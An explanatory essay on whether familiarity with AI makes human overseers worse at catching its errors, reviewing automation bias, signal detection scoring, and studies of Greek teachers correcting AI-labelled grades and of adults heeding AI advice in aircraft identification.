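# Does technical familiarity with AI make human overseers worse at catching its errors?

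## What does it mean to be familiar with AI, and to catch its errors?

A human overseer is someone who checks an AI system's output and can accept, correct or reject it. Examples include a radiologist reading a scan that software has already marked up, a programmer reviewing code that an AI assistant wrote, and a teacher deciding whether a chatbot's lesson plan is fit for use.

It seems natural to give oversight work to people who know AI well, since someone who knows that chatbots invent references will check the references. But someone who has watched a system get things right for a year has a reason to stop checking, and someone who feels at home with technology may see no need for care in the first place. Whether familiarity helps or hurts overall is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what "familiar" means and how one counts errors.

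### What overseers do

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervening. Its main example is a hospital tool that highlights suspect regions in a CT scan of the head and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist compares the marks with the image and overrides the tool where it is wrong. A senior radiologist audits those decisions later, and a clinical safety officer watches the totals for signs that the tool is getting worse. The framework also covers hiring, air traffic control and automated insulin delivery.

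An overseer may spot an error but lack the authority or time to act on it, and Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives only an illusion of control. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act nevertheless requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems, to guard against risks that remain despite technical safeguards.

Overseers vary in how directly they are involved in each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the usual terms: a person *in* the loop approves every decision, a person *on* the loop watches and steps in for exceptions, and a person *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Error-catching is easiest to measure in the loop, because the person judges each output separately.

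Overseers also help train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, people compare two or more answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the chatbot so that the second model scores its answers highly. An overseer whose judgements train or grade an AI model is called an evaluator. Evaluators who regularly prefer fluent wrong answers teach the model to give more of them, so their mistakes spread further than that of a radiologist who accepts one wrong reading and may harm one patient. Errors become harder to catch as models take on work that their evaluators could not do. Scalable oversight, a set of methods for supervising AI on tasks people could not reliably judge unaided, is meant to solve this problem.

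### Four kinds of familiarity

According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), organisations usually choose as overseers either experts in the subject, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or people trained specifically to detect AI failures. The word "expert" can describe both groups, but we need to distinguish four things to work out whether familiarity helps.

- **Domain expertise** is skill in the task being checked, such as radiology or Python, whatever the person knows of AI.
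- **AI knowledge** is what a person knows about how AI systems work and fail, as measured by a test.
- **AI experience** is how much a person has used AI tools.
- **Self-rated AI knowledge** is how much a person says they know about AI or technology.

A radiologist with twenty years of practice might have used the same AI tool every working day for three years without ever learning what scans the developers trained it on or which kinds of patient it does badly with. Her domain expertise and AI experience are high, but her AI knowledge is low. She might well strongly agree on a questionnaire that she understands medical AI, because she uses it all day. A study could justify recruiting her as either "familiar with AI" or "unfamiliar with AI".

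The four kinds of familiarity are likely to affect error-catching differently. Domain expertise lets the overseer compare the AI's answer with her own. AI knowledge may help her know where to look for errors. AI experience helps her learn how often the AI is right, but only if she finds out when it was wrong; someone who has used a chatbot daily without ever checking its answers has had very little feedback. Self-rated knowledge gives her no information about the output, but it can affect how long she examines it and whether she feels confident enough to overrule the AI.

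What people say they know about AI can differ measurably from what they do know. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers a self-rating questionnaire and a test. In the questionnaire, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks." One test question was about which classroom task calls for a high temperature, the chatbot setting that makes its wording more or less random. The correct answer was brainstorming rather than writing a step-by-step guide. Correlations between self-ratings and test results ranged from 0.07 to 0.24 across sub-scales, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A group of 43 teachers rated themselves high on everything but scored comparatively low on the test, while 59 rated themselves low and scored near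 the average.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three other studies that used overall scores and found a correlation of 0.055 between self-ratings and test scores, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156. This evidence is limited because all three studies came from a single research programme and used one family of questionnaires, and the largest study carries 77% of the weight. Still, these figures don't justify using a self-rating in place of a test score. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which introduced one of the tests in that pool, describes what self-ratings capture as the "feeling of knowing", an older phrase from consumer research.

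Test scores also have limits. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a person can know that language models make things up and still fail to notice it happening in their own work under time pressure. Knowledge tests can still be useful. Verí describes a 20-question test of generative-AI literacy whose scores predicted students' performance on AI-assisted tasks better than the students' own ratings of their skill with ChatGPT did. But performing well with an AI's help is different from catching its mistakes, so a study that measures only one doesn't show how well people do the other.

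### Automation bias, complacency and algorithm aversion

Much of the vocabulary for failures of oversight comes from aviation. In the 1990s, psychologists studying pilots in highly automated cockpits began to use the term "automation bias" for following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues traced both failures to people using automated cues as a shortcut, a "replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

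An error of commission is following wrong advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study of pilots handling an engine fire, in which an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots using it shut down that engine, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. An error of omission is missing a problem that the machine failed to flag. For example, a plane on autopilot drifts off altitude, no alert sounds, and the pilot does not notice, even though the altimeter does not match the flight plan.

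An experiment by Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, shows how readily both kinds occur. Eighty undergraduates flew a simplified flight simulation and had to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid stayed silent on six events, and on another six its advice contradicted the instruments, which the students knew were always accurate. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, and only one student never did.

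On average, the students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Yet they relied on it so much that they missed obvious signals, so people's stated trust is not a safe guide to their behaviour.

Complacency, a related idea that also comes from research on people who operate automated equipment, means checking an automated system less closely because it has been reliable. It overlaps with automation bias, and writers draw the line between them differently. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form of automation bias. In the weak form, which they think closely resembles complacency, the operator never consults the evidence that contradicts the machine. In the strong form, the operator has seen that evidence and defers to the machine anyway. Both forms require contradicting evidence that the operator could have consulted, so a person who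 accepts a wrong answer that nobody in that position could have checked has made an error but has not shown automation bias.

Familiarity could lead to complacency and deference in different ways. Complacency requires experience, because users learn that a system is reliable by using it. Deferring to a machine despite contrary evidence requires only a belief that the machine is the better judge, and Jovchevski and colleagues note that a system's reputation can create this belief, just as personal experience can. A newcomer who has read a lot of enthusiastic press might therefore defer as much as an experienced user.

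People also err in the opposite direction, rejecting a machine's advice more often than its accuracy warrants. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which gave this tendency its name, studied people choosing between a statistical forecast and a human one. Watching the algorithm perform made people less willing to use it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster, because they lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake. This form of experience therefore makes people less deferential. An overseer with a strong aversion would catch many errors simply by rejecting many outputs, so a count of errors caught would overstate that overseer's skill.

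### Measuring who catches what

To score an overseer, an experimenter has to know where the errors are. Experimenters usually add known errors, called seeded errors, to the material. The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the overseer detects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the overseer rejects.

Signal detection theory, first developed for tasks like spotting a faint blip on a screen, turns these two figures into a measure of ability and a measure of attitude. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed it as a framework for AI oversight. The theory assumes that each output arouses some amount of suspicion, and that the overseer objects when the suspicion passes a threshold. Faulty outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, so some correct outputs look suspicious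 and some faulty ones look fine. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages, and measures how well the overseer can tell them apart. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold, with c = 0 midway between the two averages. An overseer with a negative c objects readily, while one with a high positive c objects only when very suspicious.

With "hits" standing for the catch rate and "false alarms" for the false-alarm rate, the formulas are:

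d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.4) is −0.25.

Take an invented case. An AI system produces 100 outputs, of which 10 contain an error, and two overseers check all of them.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
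|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (of 10) | 4 | 8 |
| Errors missed | 6 | 2 |
| Correct outputs wrongly rejected (of 90) | 2 | 12 |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 92% | 86% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.76 | 1.95 |
| Criterion, c | 1.13 | 0.13 |

For A, the catch rate is 0.4 and the false-alarm rate is 2/90, or 0.022. The z values are −0.25 and −2.01, so d′ is −0.25 + 2.01 = 1.76 and c is (0.25 + 2.01)/2 = 1.13. For B, the catch rate is 0.8 and the false-alarm rate is 0.133. The z values are 0.84 and −1.11, so d′ is 1.95 and c is about 0.13.

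A was clearly more accurate overall than B but let through three times as many errors. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well an overseer catches errors because correct outputs are so much more common than faulty ones. An overseer who approved all 100 outputs without reading them would score 90%, which is higher than B's score.

The last two rows show that A and B are about equally able to tell good outputs from bad, but B objects more readily. With only ten errors, the gap in d′ isn't meaningful, since one more catch would raise A's d′ to 2.01 and put A ahead. If A kept the same sensitivity but adopted B's criterion, A would catch between seven and eight of the ten errors and wrongly reject about 14 correct outputs, which is nearly the same as B's record.

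Nor is B simply the better overseer. That depends on what the mistakes cost. A makes four more misses than B, and B raises ten more false alarms than A, so B is preferable only if a missed error costs more than two and a half times as much as a needless rejection. In a cancer clinic it surely does. For a tool that suggests email subject lines it may not. Peh and colleagues give the general rule: the overseer should demand more evidence before objecting when errors are rare and when false alarms are costly, and less when misses are. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, A's reluctance is close to the best policy for a person of A's ability. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a matching result for people who take advice from an AI: when the AI is the more accurate party, a leaning towards accepting its advice improves the outcome. (The sign of c is reversed there, so that a positive value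 means a tendency to reject.)

The same problem arose with Skitka's students. Those with the monitoring aid handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.68 for those without. These totals favor the aid, but they don't show that its users missed about two in five of the events it failed to announce. Students without the aid hardly ever missed those events. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that even when overall performance stays the same, an AI's recommendation can change how much evidence a person requires before deciding, and therefore the kind of errors they make.

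Counting only the catches has the opposite fault. Peh and colleagues observe that it rewards suspicion. A fair test mixes the seeded errors with statements that are true but surprising, and scores the overseer on both. When a test contains few errors, an overseer may catch them all, which gives a catch rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half an error to the number caught and one to the number planted, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11. False alarms are adjusted the same way.

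### Three versions of the claim

"Familiarity makes overseers worse" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

"Worse" can mean that familiar overseers have a *lower catch rate*, so they let more errors stand when given the same outputs. This is the plainest reading and the one that matters most to a patient or a customer, but it leaves the cause open. Familiar overseers might have lost some ability to tell good outputs from bad, or they might see the same warning signs as everyone else and object less often. A reluctant overseer may need only a different instruction or a reminder of the consequences of missing an error, while one who cannot see the errors needs training or better tools, or needs to be replaced. Only a study that reports false alarms alongside catches can distinguish the two causes.

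Being worse at catching AI's errors can also mean *deferring more to a machine than to a person*. To test this, an experimenter has to present the same advice labeled as coming from an AI or from a human, and see whether people familiar with AI follow it more under the AI label. A low catch rate isn't enough to show this kind of deference, since some people go along with advice from anyone. Extra deference also does no harm where the machine is the better adviser.

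The remaining possibility is *worse calibration*. Calibration is how well a person's confidence matches how often they are right. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment on people who learn with AI assistants, uses two common measures of it. The first compares the score a person predicts with the score they get. On a six-question test, participants who had worked without AI beat their predictions by 0.93 of a question on average, compared with 0.53 for those who had used an AI with no further support, a difference small enough to be chance. The second measures whether a person is more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. A score of 0.5 means that confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. Participants scored between about 0.70 and 0.75. The two measures can disagree, because a person may know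 exactly which of their answers are doubtful and still expect too high a total.

Medical writers also use "calibrated" to describe a way of working. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, uses "calibrated reliance" for a routine in which a clinician forms hypotheses before consulting the system and then verifies any disagreement. A doctor could follow that routine faithfully and still be too sure of the result.

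Poor calibration and poor detection need not go together. An overseer who catches six errors in ten but believes they catch nine is better at detection than a colleague who catches four and believes they catch four. However, the overconfident overseer is probably slower to ask for a second opinion on the four errors they missed.

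## Do overseers who are confident with technology let more AI errors stand?

The most direct evidence that overseers who are confident with technology let more AI errors stand comes from an experiment on 1,339 Greek schoolteachers, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). The teachers saw a student's exercise with a wrong mark on it. Some read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI system had. When the mark was too low, teachers who believed an AI had given it ended up further from the correct mark than those who believed a colleague had. This difference was statistically significant among teachers who rated their own technological literacy highly, but not among those who rated it lower.

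In *AI blind spot*, an August 2026 article from Monash Business School, Megalokonomou uses this finding to warn that the people pushing AI forward in schools "may be the least likely to catch its errors". The experiment gives fairly good evidence that the AI label made teachers defer more to harsh marks, but much weaker evidence that confidence with technology was related to this.

### How the experiment worked

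The researchers recruited teachers from regular day schools, mainly through official e-mail lists and regional school boards. Teachers first answered questions about themselves, including their technological literacy, and graded a practice exercise so that the researchers could tell lenient markers from strict ones. A computer then assigned each teacher at random to one of four scenarios.

In every scenario, the teacher saw an exercise in their own subject with five answers, a list showing which answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10 that had already been given. In the two harsh scenarios, four answers were correct, so the exercise deserved 8. In the two lenient scenarios, only one was correct, so it deserved 2. Any teacher could find the three-point error by counting the correct answers. In each pair of scenarios, about half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark,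 and the rest read that an algorithmic grading system had.

The researchers created the grading errors themselves, and no AI system did any of the grading. They first checked with the chatbot model ChatGPT-4o that AI graders make similar mistakes. Teachers of the same subject saw the same exercise, so any systematic difference between the human and AI groups must come from the label.

Teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved. Goulas and colleagues scored them on what they call the grading fairness gap, which is the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

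gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

In a harsh scenario, where the correct mark is 8, a teacher who leaves the 5 alone has a gap of |5 − 8| = 3. Raising it to 7 reduces the gap to |7 − 8| = 1, and overshooting to 9 also gives a gap of 1. In a lenient scenario, where the correct mark is 2, leaving the 5 again gives a gap of 3, but raising it to 7 increases the gap to |7 − 2| = 5 because the mark was already too high.

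### Harsh marks and lenient marks

The table shows the average gaps and the statistically adjusted effect of the AI label. The 95% interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| | Mean gap, human label | Mean gap, AI label | Adjusted effect of AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh error (fair mark 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Lenient error (fair mark 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

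The AI label significantly increased the gap for harsh errors (p = 0.003). The result held when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by a point, and when they left out teachers whose marks overshot the fair one. They found no significant effect for lenient errors.

Both the paper and the press coverage describe the harsh effect as a 22% larger gap, which is the adjusted effect of 0.300 divided by 1.384. The two averages differ by only 0.200, or about 14%, though readers will probably take "22% larger" as a comparison of them. The 0.300 comes from a regression that compares teachers within the same county and field and adjusts for characteristics such as age, education and leniency on the practice exercise. Adjusting for county and field alone gives 0.264, or 19%. When a computer assigns people at random, adjustment should mainly make an estimate more precise, and 0.200 lies well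 inside the interval around 0.300, so the three estimates are compatible. The effect is real but modest, and its exact size is uncertain.

It is also unclear what teachers did differently. An extra 0.3 points could mean that one more teacher in ten left the 5 untouched instead of correcting it to 8, since a tenth of that 3-point gap is 0.3. It could also mean that just as many teachers raised the mark, but by a little less. Goulas and colleagues write that teachers let the harsh AI mark stand more often, but the average distance could be the same under either explanation.

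Most of the failure had nothing to do with AI. If every teacher had left the harsh 5 unchanged, the mean gap would have been 3, so teachers corrected only about half of the error even when they thought a colleague had made it. They could have found the error by counting to four. No group graded the work without seeing a suggested mark, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap came from the suggestion and how much from teachers' own marking habits.

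Those habits probably affect the contrast between harsh and lenient errors. Under the human label, the gap was bigger for the lenient error than for the harsh one, and Goulas and colleagues note that teachers in the lenient scenarios tended to inflate marks. Whatever the label, a generous teacher moves towards the fair mark when it is 8 and away from it when it is 2.

The label may not have mattered more for harsh errors than for lenient ones, even though its effect was significant only for harsh errors. The interval for lenient errors is wide enough to include 0.300, the estimate for harsh errors. To compare the two directly, the researchers put all the teachers into one regression, and they report that the effect of the label depended significantly on the direction of the error. A rough check from the table gives weaker evidence. The two effects differ by 0.408, with a standard error of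 about 0.28 if the harsh and lenient groups are treated as independent. The difference is then about 1.5 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of about 2. The full regression may well be more precise, but the difference between harsh and lenient errors deserves another test before anyone bases a theory on it.

### Which teachers deferred to the AI?

For harsh errors, the researchers also estimated the effect of the AI label separately for different groups of teachers.

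| Group with a significant effect | Effect of AI label on gap | Group with no significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Younger than 51 | 0.463 (p < 0.001) | Older teachers |
| Master's or doctoral degree | 0.442 (p < 0.001) | Bachelor's degree only |
| Humanities | 0.533 (p < 0.001) | STEM (science, technology and mathematics) |
| High technological literacy | 0.486 (p < 0.05) | Low technological literacy |

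None of the groups showed a significant effect for lenient errors.

The claim about confident teachers comes from the row on technological literacy, which teachers rated themselves. They used a scale from −5 ("completely disagree") to +5 ("completely agree"), and the researchers split them at the median, 4. The "low" group therefore includes teachers who gave themselves a 3, many of whom would probably call themselves good with technology. The question was also about technology in general, so a teacher who is quick with spreadsheets and interactive whiteboards could score 5 without ever having used a chatbot. Verí found that even self-ratings specific to AI barely track test scores, so this row can't show whether people who *know* more about AI let more errors stand.

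The subject row does not fit well with the idea that technical people let more AI errors stand. STEM teachers, including computer science teachers, showed no significant effect, while humanities teachers showed the largest effect in the table. Goulas and colleagues suggest that people rely more on an algorithm when the criteria for a good answer are more subjective. But each subject had its own exercise, so the differences between subjects may come from the exercises as much as from the teachers.

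### Comparing the groups properly

The table doesn't show that confident teachers defer more than unconfident ones. As with harsh and lenient errors, an effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the two effects are about the same size, because significance also depends on how precisely the researchers measured each one.

The right method is an interaction test, which estimates the *difference* between the two effects and asks whether that difference could be chance. Suppose the effect for teachers with low technological literacy was 0.11. That is roughly what the overall effect of 0.300 would imply if the two groups were the same size. Suppose also that both estimates had a standard error of 0.22, which would be consistent with the published p-value for the high group. The intervals would then be:

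- **High literacy:** 0.49, with an interval from about 0.06 to 0.92. This excludes zero, so it is significant.
- **Low literacy:** 0.11, with an interval from about −0.32 to 0.54. This includes zero, so it is not.
- **Difference between them:** 0.38, with an interval from about −0.23 to 0.99. This includes zero too.

The standard error of the difference is √(0.22² + 0.22²) = 0.31, which is larger than either estimate's standard error because it combines the uncertainty of both. With these assumed figures, the data would be compatible with confident teachers deferring much more than the others, or slightly less.

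Goulas and colleagues ran interaction tests for their subgroups, but they do not say in the main text that confident teachers differed significantly from the rest. Their estimates suggest that the groups differ, though they note that the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including age, and advise interpreting the differences "cautiously". Overlap is only a rough guide, because the difference between two estimates can be significant even when their intervals overlap slightly. Monash University's news release on the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, omits the caution.

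The literacy result is a lead to follow up for other reasons too. The researchers looked for differences by at least nine characteristics, including gender, teaching experience and study abroad, and each added comparison makes it more likely that one will look important by chance. There is also no public record that they planned the literacy comparison in advance. *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), registered before the experiment began, describes a plan for 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label. The public part of the registration lists no subgroups and does not separate harsh errors from lenient ones, but some fields are private and could contain the plan.

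Even a clear difference between the groups would not show what caused it. Younger teachers may well be more confident with technology and more likely to have a master's degree. If so, three rows of the table could describe many of the same people, who might defer because of their age, their training or something nobody measured. "Younger" here includes everyone up to the age of 50.

### Deferring to AI is not the same as missing more errors

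All the estimates in the subgroup table compare two labels. They show how much *further* from the fair mark a group ended up when the label said AI. They do not show which group ended up furthest from it. An invented example shows how much this matters:

| | Confident teachers | Less confident teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap, human label | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Mean gap, AI label | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Effect of the AI label | 0.5 | 0.1 |

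The confident teachers in this table are five times as sensitive to the label as their colleagues, but they still correct the AI's marks better. A head teacher who looked only at sensitivity to the label (the bottom row) would choose the wrong people to check AI marks. Monash Business School describes younger, postgraduate and technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. That claim is about whether teachers correct the AI's marks (the middle row), but the subgroup estimates all measure sensitivity to the label.

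The experiment therefore tests whether people defer more to a machine than to a person, and provides little evidence about who has the lower catch rate. It also can't measure a false-alarm rate, because every mark that teachers saw was wrong.

### Did teachers think the AI was a better grader?

After entering their own mark, teachers rated whoever had given the 5 on ability, understanding, fairness, good intentions and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings to explain why the label mattered. In their account, teachers see a harsh mark as a sign of ability, so they leave a harsh AI's mark unchanged.

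The account depends on a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate factor and a part that does not. The part that passes through perceived ability is *a* × *b*, where *a* is how much the AI label changes teachers' ratings of the grader's ability, and *b* is how much the gap grows with each extra point of rated ability among teachers who saw the same label. For harsh errors, this product was 0.218, which is 73% of the total effect of 0.300. The same calculation for perceived responsibility gave 0.143, or 47%. These shares overlap and add up to more than 100% because teachers who think a grader is able tend to think it responsible too.

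A positive product means that *a* and *b* have the same sign. The researchers take both to be positive and say that the AI label went with higher perceived ability. But a few paragraphs earlier, they report that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the algorithm in both the harsh and the lenient scenarios. If that is right, *a* is negative, so *b* must be too. Teachers who thought more highly of the grader would then have corrected its harsh mark more fully, which is the opposite of the researchers' explanation.

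The statistical adjustments might turn a very small negative *a* into a very small positive one, but a value so close to zero would be unlikely to produce such a clear indirect effect.

Part of the confusion may come from comparing across scenarios. Teachers rated the algorithm's ability about two points below the human's when the mark was lenient, and the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. The researchers report that the direction of the error changed teachers' opinion of the human grader but not of the algorithm. The gap seems to have narrowed because teachers thought less of a harsh human, not because they thought more of a harsh AI. They still rated the algorithm lower in both cases, so this can't explain why they deferred to it more.

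The lenient results do fit together. Teachers rated the algorithm as less able, higher ratings went with larger gaps, and the product was −0.285.

Megalokonomou describes the findings differently in an interview. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes her saying that teachers rated AI as "less fair, less competent, and less accountable" than a colleague but still deferred to its harsh marks, a contradiction she found the most surprising result. That would mean teachers' opinions of the AI's ability do not explain their behaviour, but according to the mediation analysis they largely do.

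As published, the two statements about ability are inconsistent. Anyone can calculate the separate values of *a* and *b* for the harsh scenario from the anonymised data the researchers have deposited, and these would show which statement is wrong. There is also a discrepancy in the mediation table, where the direct and indirect effects for harsh errors add up to about 0.34, not 0.300. Using 0.34 would lower the share for ability from 73% to 64%.

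Even a consistent analysis could not easily separate cause from effect, because teachers rated the grader after deciding on a mark. A teacher who has just let a 5 stand has a reason to think well of the grader that gave it. The researchers chose this order so that the ratings wouldn't influence the marks, and they call the analysis suggestive rather than causal.

### From a checklist to real marking

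Goulas and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by keeping the right answer in plain view. A teacher who leaves a wrong mark unchanged is therefore probably not confused about the student's work, so the experiment isolates reluctance to overrule the source of the mark. It provides little evidence about oversight when errors are hard to see. The researchers note that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make teachers rely more on the AI or more on their own judgement. Real grading tools may also come with explanations, confidence scores and a record of past accuracy.

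They nevertheless argue that experts who miss visible errors are even less likely to detect subtle ones. That is plausible, but the survey gave teachers little reason to try hard. Half finished it within about seven minutes, and no real student stood to lose three points. Teachers may be more careful when a pupil's grade is at stake, or less careful after marking dozens of scripts in an evening.

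Each teacher also saw only one labeled mark, so none could learn whether this system was reliable or become complacent about it during the experiment. Whatever made teachers defer to the AI was therefore present before the experiment began.

The sample was also limited to teachers in Greece, and they were older and better educated than Greek teachers as a whole. Their average age was 49, compared with 40 nationally, and 8% had a doctorate, compared with about 2%. The researchers recommend training teachers to audit AI marks, but their experiment did not test any training.

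The published subgroup estimates also leave out the most obvious measure of familiarity with AI, which is how much teachers use it. At the end of the survey, 48% of the teachers said they used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons, and 26% had never tried them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, registered a follow-up with about 1,500 teachers that should fill several of the gaps. Some teachers will grade without any AI suggestion, some will see an AI's mark, and some will see the mark with a short explanation. For part of the material, the researchers will vary whether the AI is right, so they can count false alarms as well as caught errors. They also plan to compare teachers by how much they have used AI before.

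## Is a little knowledge of AI riskier than none or a great deal?

Goulas and colleagues divided the Greek teachers in their study by whether they rated their own technological literacy highly. Comparing two groups can show only whether deference to AI is higher or lower in one than in the other, but deference may rise and then fall as knowledge increases. People who know nothing about AI may distrust it, and people who know a lot may know where it fails. Those in between may know enough to be impressed by it without knowing enough to be careful.

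Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this idea in a preregistered experiment on about 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with a moderate background in AI changed their answers on an AI's advice most often, and people with very little or a great deal did so less. The increase from little background to some is fairly well supported, but the decline among people with a great deal is much less certain because hardly anyone in the sample knew that much. The experiment also counted good and bad advice together, so it measured how readily people defer to AI, which is only part of how well they catch its errors.

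### The aircraft experiment

The participants were representative samples of about 1,000 adults each from the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, plus similar samples of urban adults from China and Russia. They learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by a few visible features. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten real rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and only 7 or 10 seconds to look.

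After the participant answered, a "team member" recommended an answer, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. A computer randomly selected the team member and whether the advice was right. In some rounds the participant received no advice and the first answer stood. Horowitz and Kahn counted any change of answer as a switch, and participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice.

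They scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1 by combining three measures:

- **Knowledge** (one fifth of the index) was the score on two quiz questions about AI.
- **Familiarity** (two fifths) was how much the person had heard about AI from friends, the news or elsewhere.
- **Experience** (two fifths) covered programming, and whether the person had used particular applications and thought of them as AI.

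Knowledge got the smallest weight because the quiz was so hard that only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both questions fully correctly. Four fifths of the index therefore comes from what people said about themselves. Someone who reads a lot of AI news and uses several AI applications could score well without knowing how these systems fail.

### How much of the curve do the data pin down?

The table shows the estimated chance that a person switches after advice from an AI, with other characteristics held at their averages.

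| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

On the full index, the difference between the bottom and the peak is one extra switch in every 20 rounds. Skill at the task mattered at least as much. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. Familiarity shows the biggest rise in the table, so having heard about AI seems to matter more here than knowing how it works.

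To draw the curve for the full index, Horowitz and Kahn fitted an equation in which the log-odds of switching depend on a person's score, x, and on its square:

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289x − 1.547x²

The constant stands for everything else in the model. The curve peaks at x = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. But about three quarters of the participants scored below 0.313, so most of the sample is in the range where the curve is still rising.

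The 16% figure at the top is for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At x = 1 the two terms add up to −0.258, which lowers a 20% chance of switching to 16%. The highest score in the sample was 0.86, where the same equation gives about 19%. The fitted curve therefore implies that the participants with the most AI background deferred about as much as those with none.

The fitted curve also can't level off, because its equation has a squared term. A relationship that rose and then stayed flat would therefore produce a negative squared term too. The simple averages, calculated without an equation, do show a fall. They peak at a score of about 0.2, close to the middle of the sample, then drop and level out beyond 0.31. By these averages, the typical person is the most deferential, whereas on the fitted curve it is someone with considerably more AI background than most. A separate estimate of the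 slope among high scorers, with its margin of error, would help to show whether switching falls there.

### Switching is not the same as missing an error

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the low end of the curve as slight algorithm aversion, the middle as automation bias and the high end as roughly appropriate reliance. The switching rate alone can't support these labels, because switching is the right choice when the advice is correct.

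The appropriate rate is itself hard to determine. If the types of advice were equally common, as the counts suggest, the advice was right half the time, which is no better than chance for a choice between two answers. A good overseer would have ignored the adviser's reputation and looked at the aircraft again. Many participants could not have gained much from looking, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing.

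An analysis in the paper's appendix comes closer to measuring error-catching because it counts only switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of these switches that were improvements rose from about 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. This suggests that AI background helped people choose *when* to defer. The result is more favorable to familiarity than the switching curve, but it also depends on the small number of people with the most AI background.

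### Cadets at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets scored higher on every measure of AI background, and 14% of them got both quiz questions right.

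The error comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516), and the public in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). These totals appear to include trials in which the AI was right. If it was wrong in half of the trials, the cadets followed about 8% of its wrong recommendations and the public about 18%, close to the estimates from the researchers' regression.

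The real gap between the public and the cadets is probably wider, because only people who start with the right answer can be talked out of it, and the cadets started right more often. They got 77% of practice rounds correct, compared with 52% for the public. If accuracy was similar in the easier rounds, wrong AI advice made the public give up a correct answer about a third of the time (18/52) and the cadets about a tenth of the time (8/77).

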